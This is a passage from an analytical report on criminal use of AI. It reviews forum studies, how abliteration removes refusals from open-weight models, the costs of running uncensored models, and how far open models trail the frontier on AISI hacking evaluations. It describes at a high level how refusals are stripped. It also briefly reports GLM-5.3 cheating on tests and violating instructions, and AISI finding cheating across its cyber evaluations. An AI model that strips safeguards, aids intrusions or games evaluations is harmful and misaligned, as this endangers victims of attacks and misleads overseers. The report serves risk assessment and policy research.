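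### Other studies of the forums

Trend Micro researchers Sancho and Ciancaglini reached many of the same conclusions in *Hype vs. Reality* (2023). They found that most conversations about AI were about removing ChatGPT's restrictions or finding a criminal alternative to it. They thought WormGPT was probably the only custom model among the products they saw, and that most of the others passed requests to ChatGPT or Google's Bard. They argued that criminals had no real need for their own model because ChatGPT already worked well enough.

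Yet they also claimed that AI had "tremendously lowered" the bar to becoming a cybercriminal and that anyone could now create malware without knowing how to code. Their own examples do not support this. One was a bot that inflated play counts on a music site, which its maker had pieced together from several ChatGPT answers. The others mostly involved people who could already program.

Sophos's study, published that November, covered two Russian-language forums, Exploit and XSS, and two English-language ones, Breach Forums and Hackforums. It found fewer than 100 posts about AI on two of the four forums, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. It counted ten products like WormGPT, although at least two were not advertised as criminal tools. Users accused several of the sellers of fraud. Someone who tried the demo of XXXGPT found that it still refused requests.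 XSS's administrator had built a chatbot for forum members on an OpenAI model, and it refused when a member asked how to write malware.

*Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, Sophos' January 2025 follow-up to its research from a year earlier, reports only three new criminal chatbots, one with a dead link. A leading Russian-language forum had fewer than 150 posts about language models in a year, while its section for trading access to companies' networks had over 600 threads. The main change was that a few sellers had added AI to tools for sending spam. Sophos found no evidence of anyone using AI to develop new exploits or malware. Users who passed off ChatGPT's code as their own risked ridicule or a formal complaint.

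Dupont and colleagues, whose work Hughes and colleagues cite as the closest to their own, read far fewer threads but covered more selective forums. They found 12,707 threads using an AI search tool from Flare, the security company where Paquette works. After excluding many irrelevant threads, they kept 163 from 21 forums, with 2,264 messages by 1,661 people. They judged that about 32% of these threads showed high technical expertise.

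Forum users discussed misusing mainstream products in 61 of these threads and criminal products in another 50. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 mainstream threads, and DeepSeek in 17. Users mentioned 27 criminal products, but 21 of them came up only once or twice. Some users feared that a criminal chatbot might be a police trap or might take the data they had stolen. Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminals were still at the stage of curious experimentation.

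| Study | Period | What the researchers examined | Finding on criminal chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sancho and Ciancaglini | To August 2023 | Several forums and Telegram channels | Mostly wrappers or scams |
| Sophos, first study | 2023 | Four forums | Ten products, much suspicion |
| Sophos, follow-up | The following year | A selection of forums | Three new products |
| Dupont and colleagues | January to July 2025 | 163 threads on 21 forums | 27 products, few mentioned often |
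| Hughes and colleagues | November 2022 to July 2026 | 3,203 threads, then 575 more | No significant evidence of success |

The five studies are not independent, because several covered the same forums and some of the same products, and all of them depend on what people chose to post. Their agreement still has some value as evidence, because Sophos, Trend Micro and Flare sell security products or services and would gain more from finding a serious threat.

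### What successful users might not say

Offenders who find a profitable use for AI have good reason to keep quiet about it, and Dupont and colleagues warn that forum members may share common knowledge but keep their best methods to themselves. Undercover police and security analysts also write some of the posts. A small group of users writes much of the content. Sundriyal and colleagues found that 8.8% of users on Dread had written 48.4% of the content there.

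Hughes and colleagues reasonably reply that forum members gain status by showing off skill and money by selling methods, so if AI had made novices much more capable, somebody would have started selling guides or tools based on it. The researchers found evidence of this for spam and romance fraud, where AI did help, but very little for hacking. This makes it unlikely that ordinary forum members had widespread success and hid it. It is much weaker evidence about a few capable people, who could earn more by using a method than by selling it.

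The most capable attackers may not be on these forums at all. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join and excluded state hackers. They acknowledge that their study also leaves out closed groups and larger criminal organisations. Dupont and colleagues fill part of the gap by including Exploit and XSS, which they class among the elite forums that admit members by invitation or after vetting. Members there were also sceptical about AI-written malware, but strangers read each other's posts even on vetted forums.

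Investigations of real attacks are a useful check because they don't depend on what offenders say. Sophos (2026) reviewed 661 cases that its response teams had handled between November 2024 and October 2025 and found that attackers had made few changes to their tools and methods. This is consistent with the forum discussions, at least up to late 2025. But Compare the Cloud's *Sophos finds AI compressing cyberattack timelines from weeks to days* (2026) reports that an attacker ran 12 AI agents inside a victim's network, and that the agents wrote and tested 80 exploit modules within days. Attackers who can do this have little reason to seek free copies of WormGPT.

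## Open-weight models without refusals and models tuned for penetration testing

Forum users who run an open-weight model on their own machine can alter it to stop it refusing, or download a copy that somebody else has altered. They don't need jailbreaks to get around its refusals.

### Why the developer cannot restore the refusals

A chat model learns most of what it knows, including programming and computer security, from an enormous amount of text. Later, the developer usually trains it to refuse some requests, using far fewer examples. The model already has the skills by then, and researchers have found that they can remove the refusals while leaving those skills largely intact.

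*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. While a model processes a request, its internal state is a long list of numbers, and a "direction" is a particular pattern in them. In each model, the researchers found one direction on which refusing depended. Erasing it made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Since the effect worked both ways, the direction probably controls refusals rather than merely accompanying them. The researchers could also make the erasure permanent without retraining the model. People now call this kind of alteration abliteration.

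*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in several languages, cites later work by some researchers who found that many directions can control refusals, and by others who found that recognising harm is separate from refusing. A model that no longer refuses may therefore still detect that a request is harmful.

A developer cannot restore the refusals in a copy of its model on someone else's computer, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of open-weight models as irreversible.

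Developers can try to make their next model harder to alter, but results so far are mixed. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that the newer ones were not consistently more resistant. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls protections for open-weight models immature, although it mentions evidence that leaving harmful topics out of the training data prevents misuse more reliably. Leaving out hacking would be difficult, because fixing a flaw requires much of the same knowledge as exploiting it.

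### Thousands of altered models

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR published by WXXI News. The report draws on research by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a university centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. NCITE found that abliterated models outnumbered models on the site whose refusals had been removed in other ways.

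In September, NCITE (2026) gave a lower figure of more than 5,000, but said the number was steadily rising. The two figures probably differ because they were counted differently or on different dates, not because the number fell.

Many listings are copies of the same model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies that need less memory. If the 6,000 listings in NPR's count include copies at the same rate, they represent about 1,800 originals. Many of the originals are altered versions of models from the same few families, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. 10a Labs' figures are approximate too, because it used an AI model to classify the listings and nobody checked the model's labels against human judgements.

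*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had 20 million downloads, or about 11% of the total. Programmers use this ordinary Mistral release for all sorts of purposes, so the download figures are poor evidence of how many people wanted a model for crime.

Removing a model's refusals used to require an expert. In late 2025, a programmer released a free tool that automates the work, and NPR reports that it can take as little as a few minutes. 10a Labs found that the number of new original uncensored models published per month rose from about 89 before the tool's release to about 338 after it. Most users don't need the tool, because they can download a model that someone else has already modified.

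Hugging Face can remove a model, but copies remain under other accounts and on other sites. After 10a Labs collected its data, one account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face, but other copies were still circulating. Three accounts had made about half of all the compressed copies, so action against a few accounts could slow the supply of new copies. It would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

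10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classed 16% as cybersecurity tools and 25% as explicitly malicious, though the two groups may overlap. The programs had about 11,600 stars in total, which GitHub users give to projects they like. They averaged about seven stars each, so most probably had few users. The number of new programs began to rise quickly in mid-2025, before the automated tool existed but around the time uncensored models became easier to install. Ease of installation may therefore matter more to users than having hundreds more models to choose from.

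### The response of lawmakers

NCITE let members of the US House of Representatives try altered models at a closed briefing on 22 April 2026, as Nickel reported in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI* (2026). Andrew Garbarino, the chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Another member, Andy Ogles, said he was struck by how easy most of the tools were to obtain. NCITE gave a second demonstration on 1 September, when a congressional aide asked a chatbot whether he should carry out the terrorist attack it had just planned, and it replied that he should.

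The demonstrations showed lawmakers that these models exist and will answer almost anything. They did not test whether the answers were correct or more useful than a web search, and they were mostly about terrorism, not hacking.

A week after the April briefing, Garbarino and the chair of the House's China committee announced an investigation into Chinese AI models, including open-weight ones (House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026)). Restricting Chinese models would do little about models that lack refusals, since 57% of the altered models in 10a Labs' data came from Western originals and 38% from Chinese ones. In August, the Trump administration introduced voluntary government checks of new AI models, but all open-source models are exempt, according to Wright's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards,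 One Company Is Building a Model* (2026).

### How much ability a model loses

Arditi and colleagues reported that removing refusals had a "minimal effect on other capabilities". Several researchers have since checked this by giving a model the same tests before and after the change.

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) covers three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each altered with three different tools to remove refusals. The altered models were tested on general knowledge, school mathematics and everyday reasoning. In eight of the nine cases, the average loss was under two percentage points. In the ninth, Yi-1.5-9B's mathematics score fell from 70.9% to 52.1%. The other two tools left that model's mathematics score almost unchanged, so the drop came from how the tool removed the refusals and was avoidable.

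Larger models have also lost little. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports general-knowledge scores for six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. One lost 2.1 points, and the other five changed by less than one point in either direction, too little to mean much on a 1,000-question test.

Young's study is the most useful because it includes recent models, such as Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and tests coding as well as knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Across 42 altered models, average scores changed by −4.2 to +0.9 points. Some individual scores fell further, including one coding test score that fell 13.2 points.

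Some of Young's altered models still refused most harmful requests, so they may have kept their ability partly because the alteration had little effect. But he also tested eight versions published by other people, and four of these refused less often than his best version of the same model while their average scores stayed within one point of the original's. Someone who downloads a well-made altered model can therefore get nearly all of the original's measured ability with very few refusals.

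Removing refusals may hurt performance more on harder tests. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that four models that work through a problem before answering generally did worse on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult reasoning questions after their refusals were removed. This matters for hacking, which often requires a long chain of correct steps.

Removing refusals can also change a model in ways that ability tests don't show. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), models had to bet on financial markets. The altered models bet on a rise 7.4 to 12.2 percentage points more often than the originals on identical evidence, and they used fewer words expressing doubt. Neither version predicted the market better than chance. If the same happens with code, a beginner may get fewer warnings that a program might not work.

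### Willing but not more able

Removing a model's refusals makes it willing to attempt a task but gives it no new knowledge or skill. Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this most clearly in *Willing but Unable*. They wanted examples of insecure code for training programs that detect flaws, so they asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's programming model, to add an SQL injection flaw to safe Python programs from two collections. The 2023 chatbot tests also featured this type of flaw.

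| Parameters | Requests refused before the change | Success at adding the flaw after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Almost none | 25–48% |
| 7 billion | 73% in one collection, 5% in the other | 89–90% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 88–97% |

After the change, all three models refused almost nothing. The largest model went from refusing every request to succeeding at about nine in ten, so it already had the ability but had refused to use it. The smallest had hardly ever refused, and it still failed more than half the time. Someone who finds a small uncensored model useless may therefore blame its remaining restrictions when the model actually lacks the ability.

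Carleo and colleagues used three programs to look for the flaw in each result, then manually checked everything that any of them flagged. This is a much better test than seeing whether a chatbot complies. But the task was easy, because the request named the flaw and explained how to create it. Finding an unknown flaw in someone else's software is far harder, and the test provides no evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model could do it.

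An answer without a refusal can still fail to help. In Young's main tests, a classifier judged 75.1% of the unrefused answers to be harmful; the rest avoided the question or gave the user nothing dangerous. He also cites an experiment in which removing refusals raised a model's score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50, while the share of unsafe requests it complied with rose from 0.10 to 0.47.

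In the inequality from the section on marginal risk, pS is an offender's chance of success with a substitute. Removing refusals raises pS only to the level that the model's ability allows. The main question is therefore how good the best open models are at hacking, which depends on the companies that train them and very little on the people who remove their refusals.

### Models with extra security training

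Unlike removing refusals, further training on security material can make a model more skilled. WhiteRabbitNeo, a security model that some criminals also use, has versions based on several general models, including Qwen2.5-Coder. Cisco Talos found that WhiteRabbitNeo readily wrote offensive security tools and phishing emails, but did not report whether the tools worked.

Cisco's 2025 model Foundation-Sec-8B is intended for defenders, who might use it to sort security alerts or summarise reports about attackers. It is Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, further trained on security texts. In Cisco's tests, it matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on some security tasks. Those tasks mainly measured knowledge, and a model can answer questions about an attack without being able to carry it out.

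*Ablating Safety* (2026) reports that further training raised its models' mean score on security tasks from 0.46 to 0.87. This is probably the experiment that Young cites, since the starting score is the same, and in that experiment removing refusals alone raised the score to only 0.50. The comparison strongly suggests that a tester who wants a better security model should train it, not just remove its refusals. But models tend to improve most at tasks that resemble their training examples, so the gain may be much smaller on an unfamiliar target.

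None of this shows that a small model with security training is better at breaking into systems than a much larger general one, and some professionals have chosen the larger model. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) describes a team that carries out authorised attacks and wanted the best possible model for its work. The team chose Kimi K2, a general model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and removed only its cybersecurity refusals. This is evidence of one group's preference, not a measurement of performance. Security-tuned models do have a lasting disadvantage, however, because each is based on a general model from a particular date, and a newer general model may overtake it within months.

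### The software around the model

When a model only answers questions, the user has to run the code and report the errors. Agent software does this work by letting the model use tools, see the results and try again. *AVIATOR* (2025) tested such a system on adding flaws to safe code. With Qwen2.5-Coder models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, a full system that divided the work into many steps did better than a single agent at every size. Larger models also did better with the same software. Someone comparing two hacking tools therefore needs to know both the model and the software, because good agent software can make a mediocre model look stronger than it is.

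Agent software also makes refusals more disruptive. If a model has a 5% chance of refusing each step and one refusal stops the attack, an agent will get through a 20-step attack only about 36% of the time. The team that altered Kimi K2 said an uncensored model greatly increased what its agent could do without help.

Removing refusals does not change how often a model makes mistakes, and mistakes compound over many steps just as refusals do. A model that never refuses but makes an unrecoverable error in 5% of steps will also finish only 36% of the time.

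### The cost of running a model

A model's parameters have to fit in the computer's memory. The number of gigabytes needed is roughly

billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often release models at 16 bits per parameter, and compressed copies commonly use 4. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 GB of memory at 16 bits, or 4 GB at 4 bits. Kimi K2 would need about 500 GB at 4 bits. The text the model is processing takes up some more memory.

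Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anyone with a $400 laptop could run a model without refusals. This is plausible for a small model. 10a Labs found that 41% of the altered models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops. Carleo and colleagues ran all three of their models on a laptop with 32 GB of memory and no separate graphics processor, although they allowed up to ten minutes for each answer.

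When memory is limited, a larger compressed model often works better than a smaller uncompressed one. In the *AVIATOR* experiments, a 32-billion-parameter model performed almost as well compressed to 4 bits as it did uncompressed. Even at 2 bits, it succeeded at 92.4% of one set of tasks, compared with 75.2% for an uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model that needed about as much memory. At 1 bit, its performance collapsed.

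Larger models need a server. One graphics processor with 80 GB of memory would be enough for a compressed 32-billion-parameter model, while Kimi K2 would need about eight. Rental prices vary between companies and over time, but at an assumed $2.50 an hour per processor, running Kimi K2 would cost $20 an hour, or $960 for a weekend and $14,400 for a month of continuous use.

A user can also pay a company that hosts an uncensored model. 10a Labs reports that one such service charges $0.20 per million input tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. $20 therefore buys 100 million input tokens, although the model's answers cost extra. A criminal chatbot often costs at least $20 a month, and its model may be no better.

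| Option | Approximate size of model | Cost | Who can see the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with 8 to 16 GB of memory | Up to 14 billion parameters, compressed | From about $400 for the laptop | Only the user |
| One rented graphics processor | Up to 100 billion parameters, compressed | $2.50 an hour (assumed) | Normally only the user, but the rental company has an account for the customer |
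| Eight rented graphics processors | About a trillion parameters, compressed | $20 an hour (assumed) | As above |
| Hosted uncensored model | Depends on the service | $0.20 per million input tokens at one service, plus output | The hosting company |

A hosted service is the cheapest way for an occasional user to reach a large model. At the assumed price, renting one processor for an hour costs as much as 12.5 million input tokens. Someone also has to set up the rented server, which a beginner probably could not do. A ransomware group could do it and could easily afford the rental.

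Companies have started to openly sell large models without refusals. According to Wright, a Californian start-up began offering a version of GLM-5.3 in late August 2026 and advertised it for the offensive security work that other models refuse. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of an earlier model that Hugging Face used after Hugging Face was attacked. The start-up says its version has kept all of the original's reasoning and coding ability. The tests of other models suggest that this could be nearly true, but Wright mentions no independent test of this one.

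The start-up still blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm, and its customers give up the privacy that leads some offenders to run open models themselves. An offender with little money or skill can run a small model unmonitored or use a large one on a company's servers, but will struggle to get unmonitored use of a large model.

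## How far open models trail the frontier on offensive tasks

An open-weight model's value to a refused user depends on how well it hacks compared with the assistant that refused. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, the leading open models did about as well as the best closed models, whose parameters are private, had done 4 to 7 months earlier.

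### Seventy short tasks

AISI tested two candidates for the strongest open model at hacking: GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026, and V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April. The tasks covered skills such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites, cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Of the 70 tasks, 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 suited a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 suited an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

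At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

Refusals were a minor obstacle in testing. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI retried until it complied. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit step by step (CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026)). An offender who doesn't state a malicious purpose may therefore not need a copy altered to remove refusals.

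The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices, so someone who rents hardware to run a model privately would pay a different amount.

AISI did not optimise its set-up for the open models, so it probably underestimates their ability slightly. It also warns against assuming that open models will soon repeat the jump in ability it saw in April 2026 from two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

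### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

Short tasks don't show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so AISI uses simulated networks to test this. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The model begins with access to the network and works alone, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

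Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Kimi K3 was the first open model to do so. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs.

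| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest US models, mid-2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not reported | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 11 | None reported |

The gap looks wider on this attack than on the short tasks. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even at release. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, but the headline figure of 4 to 7 months doesn't include this result. AISI gives the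 simulated networks less weight because it has only a few of them.

Kimi K3's one success in ten runs is also only a rough measurement, and its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. If it is 10%, an offender who runs the attack ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success, similar to a single run of the best closed models. A 100-million-token run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, against about $85 with Opus 4.6, so an offender could afford the repeats. But The Last Ones has no defenders, and nothing happens when the model sets off an alarm. In a real company, repeated failed attacks might well alert somebody before one succeeded.

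### Writing exploits for browsers

ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University, is close to the request that opened this subject, which was for a working exploit. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and the fix for each, and the model must build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of milestones reached, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker chooses.

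Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and Opus 4.8 38% in CAISI's tests. GLM-5.2 scored 21% there and 24% in the later assessment with AISI, where Kimi K3 scored 32%. The difference was much bigger at the last milestone, full code execution, which the most capable models achieved on 20 of the 41 flaws on average and Kimi K3 on none. An offender needs the finished exploit, so partial progress may be of little use to him unless he can finish it himself.

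The gap also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Anthropic let only selected defenders use Mythos Preview, so most refused users never had access to it. They would have been choosing between Kimi K3 and a publicly released model such as Opus 4.8, which scored only six points higher. CAISI also tested the closed models without the filters that the public versions have.

Zhipu AI released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judge that the model can build complete exploits without help, as Mythos Preview could in April. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI and gains if customers think an open rival is dangerous. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, got a similar result in its own experiment.

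Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser some time before they reach users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 work backwards from such fixes to the flaws they repaired. With about $1,000 of computing, the model built a web page that could read files on any visitor's computer. The method worked against six recent Firefox releases.

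A high score can also include cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by Irregular in which GLM-5.3 carried out some multistage attacks but also violated instructions. Closed models also cheat, and AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so the problem doesn't clearly favour open or closed models.

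### A harder network

By the end of 2026, the strongest closed models had moved well beyond The Last Ones. On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much better protection and, unlike earlier networks, no planted route for the attacker. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra solved the network in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, one Windows protection for stored login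 details was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

AISI plans to test other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), but the published results cover only OpenAI's, so the gap between open and frontier models on this network is unknown. Kimi K3 usually failed the easier attack and would probably fail this one too. If open models stay 6 to 7 months behind, one of them would match GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) in March or April 2027. Nobody has shown that this extrapolation holds for abilities this new.

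### Other estimates of the lag

Several other groups have estimated how far behind open models are. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used 291 hacking tasks and ten professional security experts, and found a lag of 5.7 months (The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index of hacking ability and places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models stood 6 to 7 months earlier. Positive Technologies gives the widest range, 5 to 13 months, but Коммерсантъ, which reports it, doesn't explain how the company calculated it.

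Some estimates of the lag measure general ability, including science, mathematics and programming. Epoch AI estimates that open models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, while CAISI (2026) put V4-Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking | January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
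| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Positive Technologies | Hacking | Not named in the press account | 5–13 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | V4-Pro | About 8 months |

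Open models' lag in general ability is a poor guide to their lag in hacking, which can be larger or smaller. Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which resembled a closed model from February 2026 in hacking but one from December 2025 in overall ability.

The table also can't be read as a trend. GLM-5.3 is stronger than GLM-5.2 but has a longer lag, because Barry used different tests and the closed models improved so much in April. Most of the hacking estimates do overlap at around 4 to 7 months, so that range is reasonable for 2026.

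A test by the company Vals, in which models attacked two mock corporate networks, suggests a smaller gap. An open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, and the best performer, an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners, completed 81%, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with another OpenAI model. Because the best model already completes about four fifths of the tasks, though, the test leaves little room to measure a larger lead.

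### Turning months into ability

A lag in months says little about what an open model cannot do. Researchers often describe a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task that it can complete at a given success rate, counted in the hours a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If open models follow the same curve some months later, their tasks are shorter by a factor of

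2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If the length of tasks that frontier models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a 4-month lead lets them complete tasks 1.8 times as long as open models can, and a 7-month lead 2.8 times as long. So when a frontier model can complete tasks that take an expert ten hours, an open model could complete tasks of about three and a half to five and a half hours. This arithmetic is illustrative, since nobody measured the gap this way, and the result depends heavily on both the doubling time and the lag.

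| Doubling time | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus Research) | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

The calculation assumes steady growth, but Help Net Security reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than AISI's trend predicted. A sudden jump at the frontier leaves open models further behind than the calculation implies until one of them matches it. The lag also grows between releases. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind when it appeared in June and about five months behind by the time Kimi K3 appeared in July.

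The formula also assumes that both models get the same amount of computing. Lyptus Research found that raising GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million to ten million tokens increased its time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. This 3.4-fold increase exceeds the whole gap at a lag of seven months. An offender might therefore make up for a weaker model by letting it work longer, which V4-Pro's price makes affordable. But this isn't reliable, because GLM-5.2 stalled on the 32-step attack even with a limit of 100 million tokens.

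The lag can shorten without the gap in ability shrinking. If the length of tasks that frontier models could complete was doubling every 8 months in 2025, as AISI thought that November, the lag of 6 to 10 months meant they could complete tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models could, and the gap has since grown slightly. If the length was already doubling every 4.7 months, the factor was 2.4 to 4.4, and the gap has shrunk.

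### What a refusal gains from the lag

Refusing to provide a given level of hacking capability delays access to it by a few months. Anthropic began restricting Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by September its researchers judged that an open model had similar abilities.

A developer can instead keep refusing whatever its newest model has just become able to do. Each capability stays out of offenders' reach for only a few months, but they are always working with older abilities. In the earlier inequality, pF stays above pS for tasks that the frontier model can complete and the open one can't. In the ten-hour example, these are roughly the tasks that would take an expert between four and ten hours. The range shifts to longer tasks as both kinds of model improve, so the developer has to keep updating what it refuses, including by allowing requests that open models now handle well. The policy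 fails if another frontier developer answers the same requests.

Open models may not meaningfully trail the frontier on easy tasks, because a better model can add little when both already succeed almost every time. On one set of school competition mathematics problems, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%, although their exploit scores were 21% and 57%. The gap is probably also small for phishing emails and simple scripts, since models much older and smaller than GLM-5.2 can write them.

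The value of a few months' lead depends on how defenders use it. Selected organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before open models caught up, according to Fasano and colleagues. But users are not protected until the fixes reach them, and the Firefox experiment shows that a published fix can help an attacker before then.

Some people doubt that the delay matters much. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level and that, more than a month later, there was little public evidence of change. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely stands by the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since someone using the Firefox flaw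 would still have to get victims to visit the page.

### Trials with people

All of these tests measure a model working alone. Someone who turns to an open model after a refusal works with it, and depending on his skill, he may make up for its weaknesses or fail to use its strengths. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models in the Zero Energy test could help a human attacker.

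*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) studied novices who used an AI agent built for penetration testing in capture-the-flag exercises, where players break into practice systems to find hidden text. The agent seemed to make it easier to start by giving novices an overview and a structure to follow, but it also raised problems of trust and dependence. The case study had no random assignment, so it can't separate the agent's effect from what the participants would have learned anyway.

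*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. People can do worse with AI, for example if they spend an hour on a wrong suggestion, so a trial needs a group without AI. Schachner's study and AISI's tests do not show how people with a frontier assistant would compare with people using a substitute. A trial could test this by randomly assigning participants of similar skill to four groups that all attack the same isolated practice network.

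| Group | Tools, besides a search engine and public hacking tools | What it would estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI | p0, success without AI |
| 2 | The best open model, with refusals removed | pS, success with a substitute |
| 3 | A frontier assistant with its safeguards off | pF, success with the assistant |
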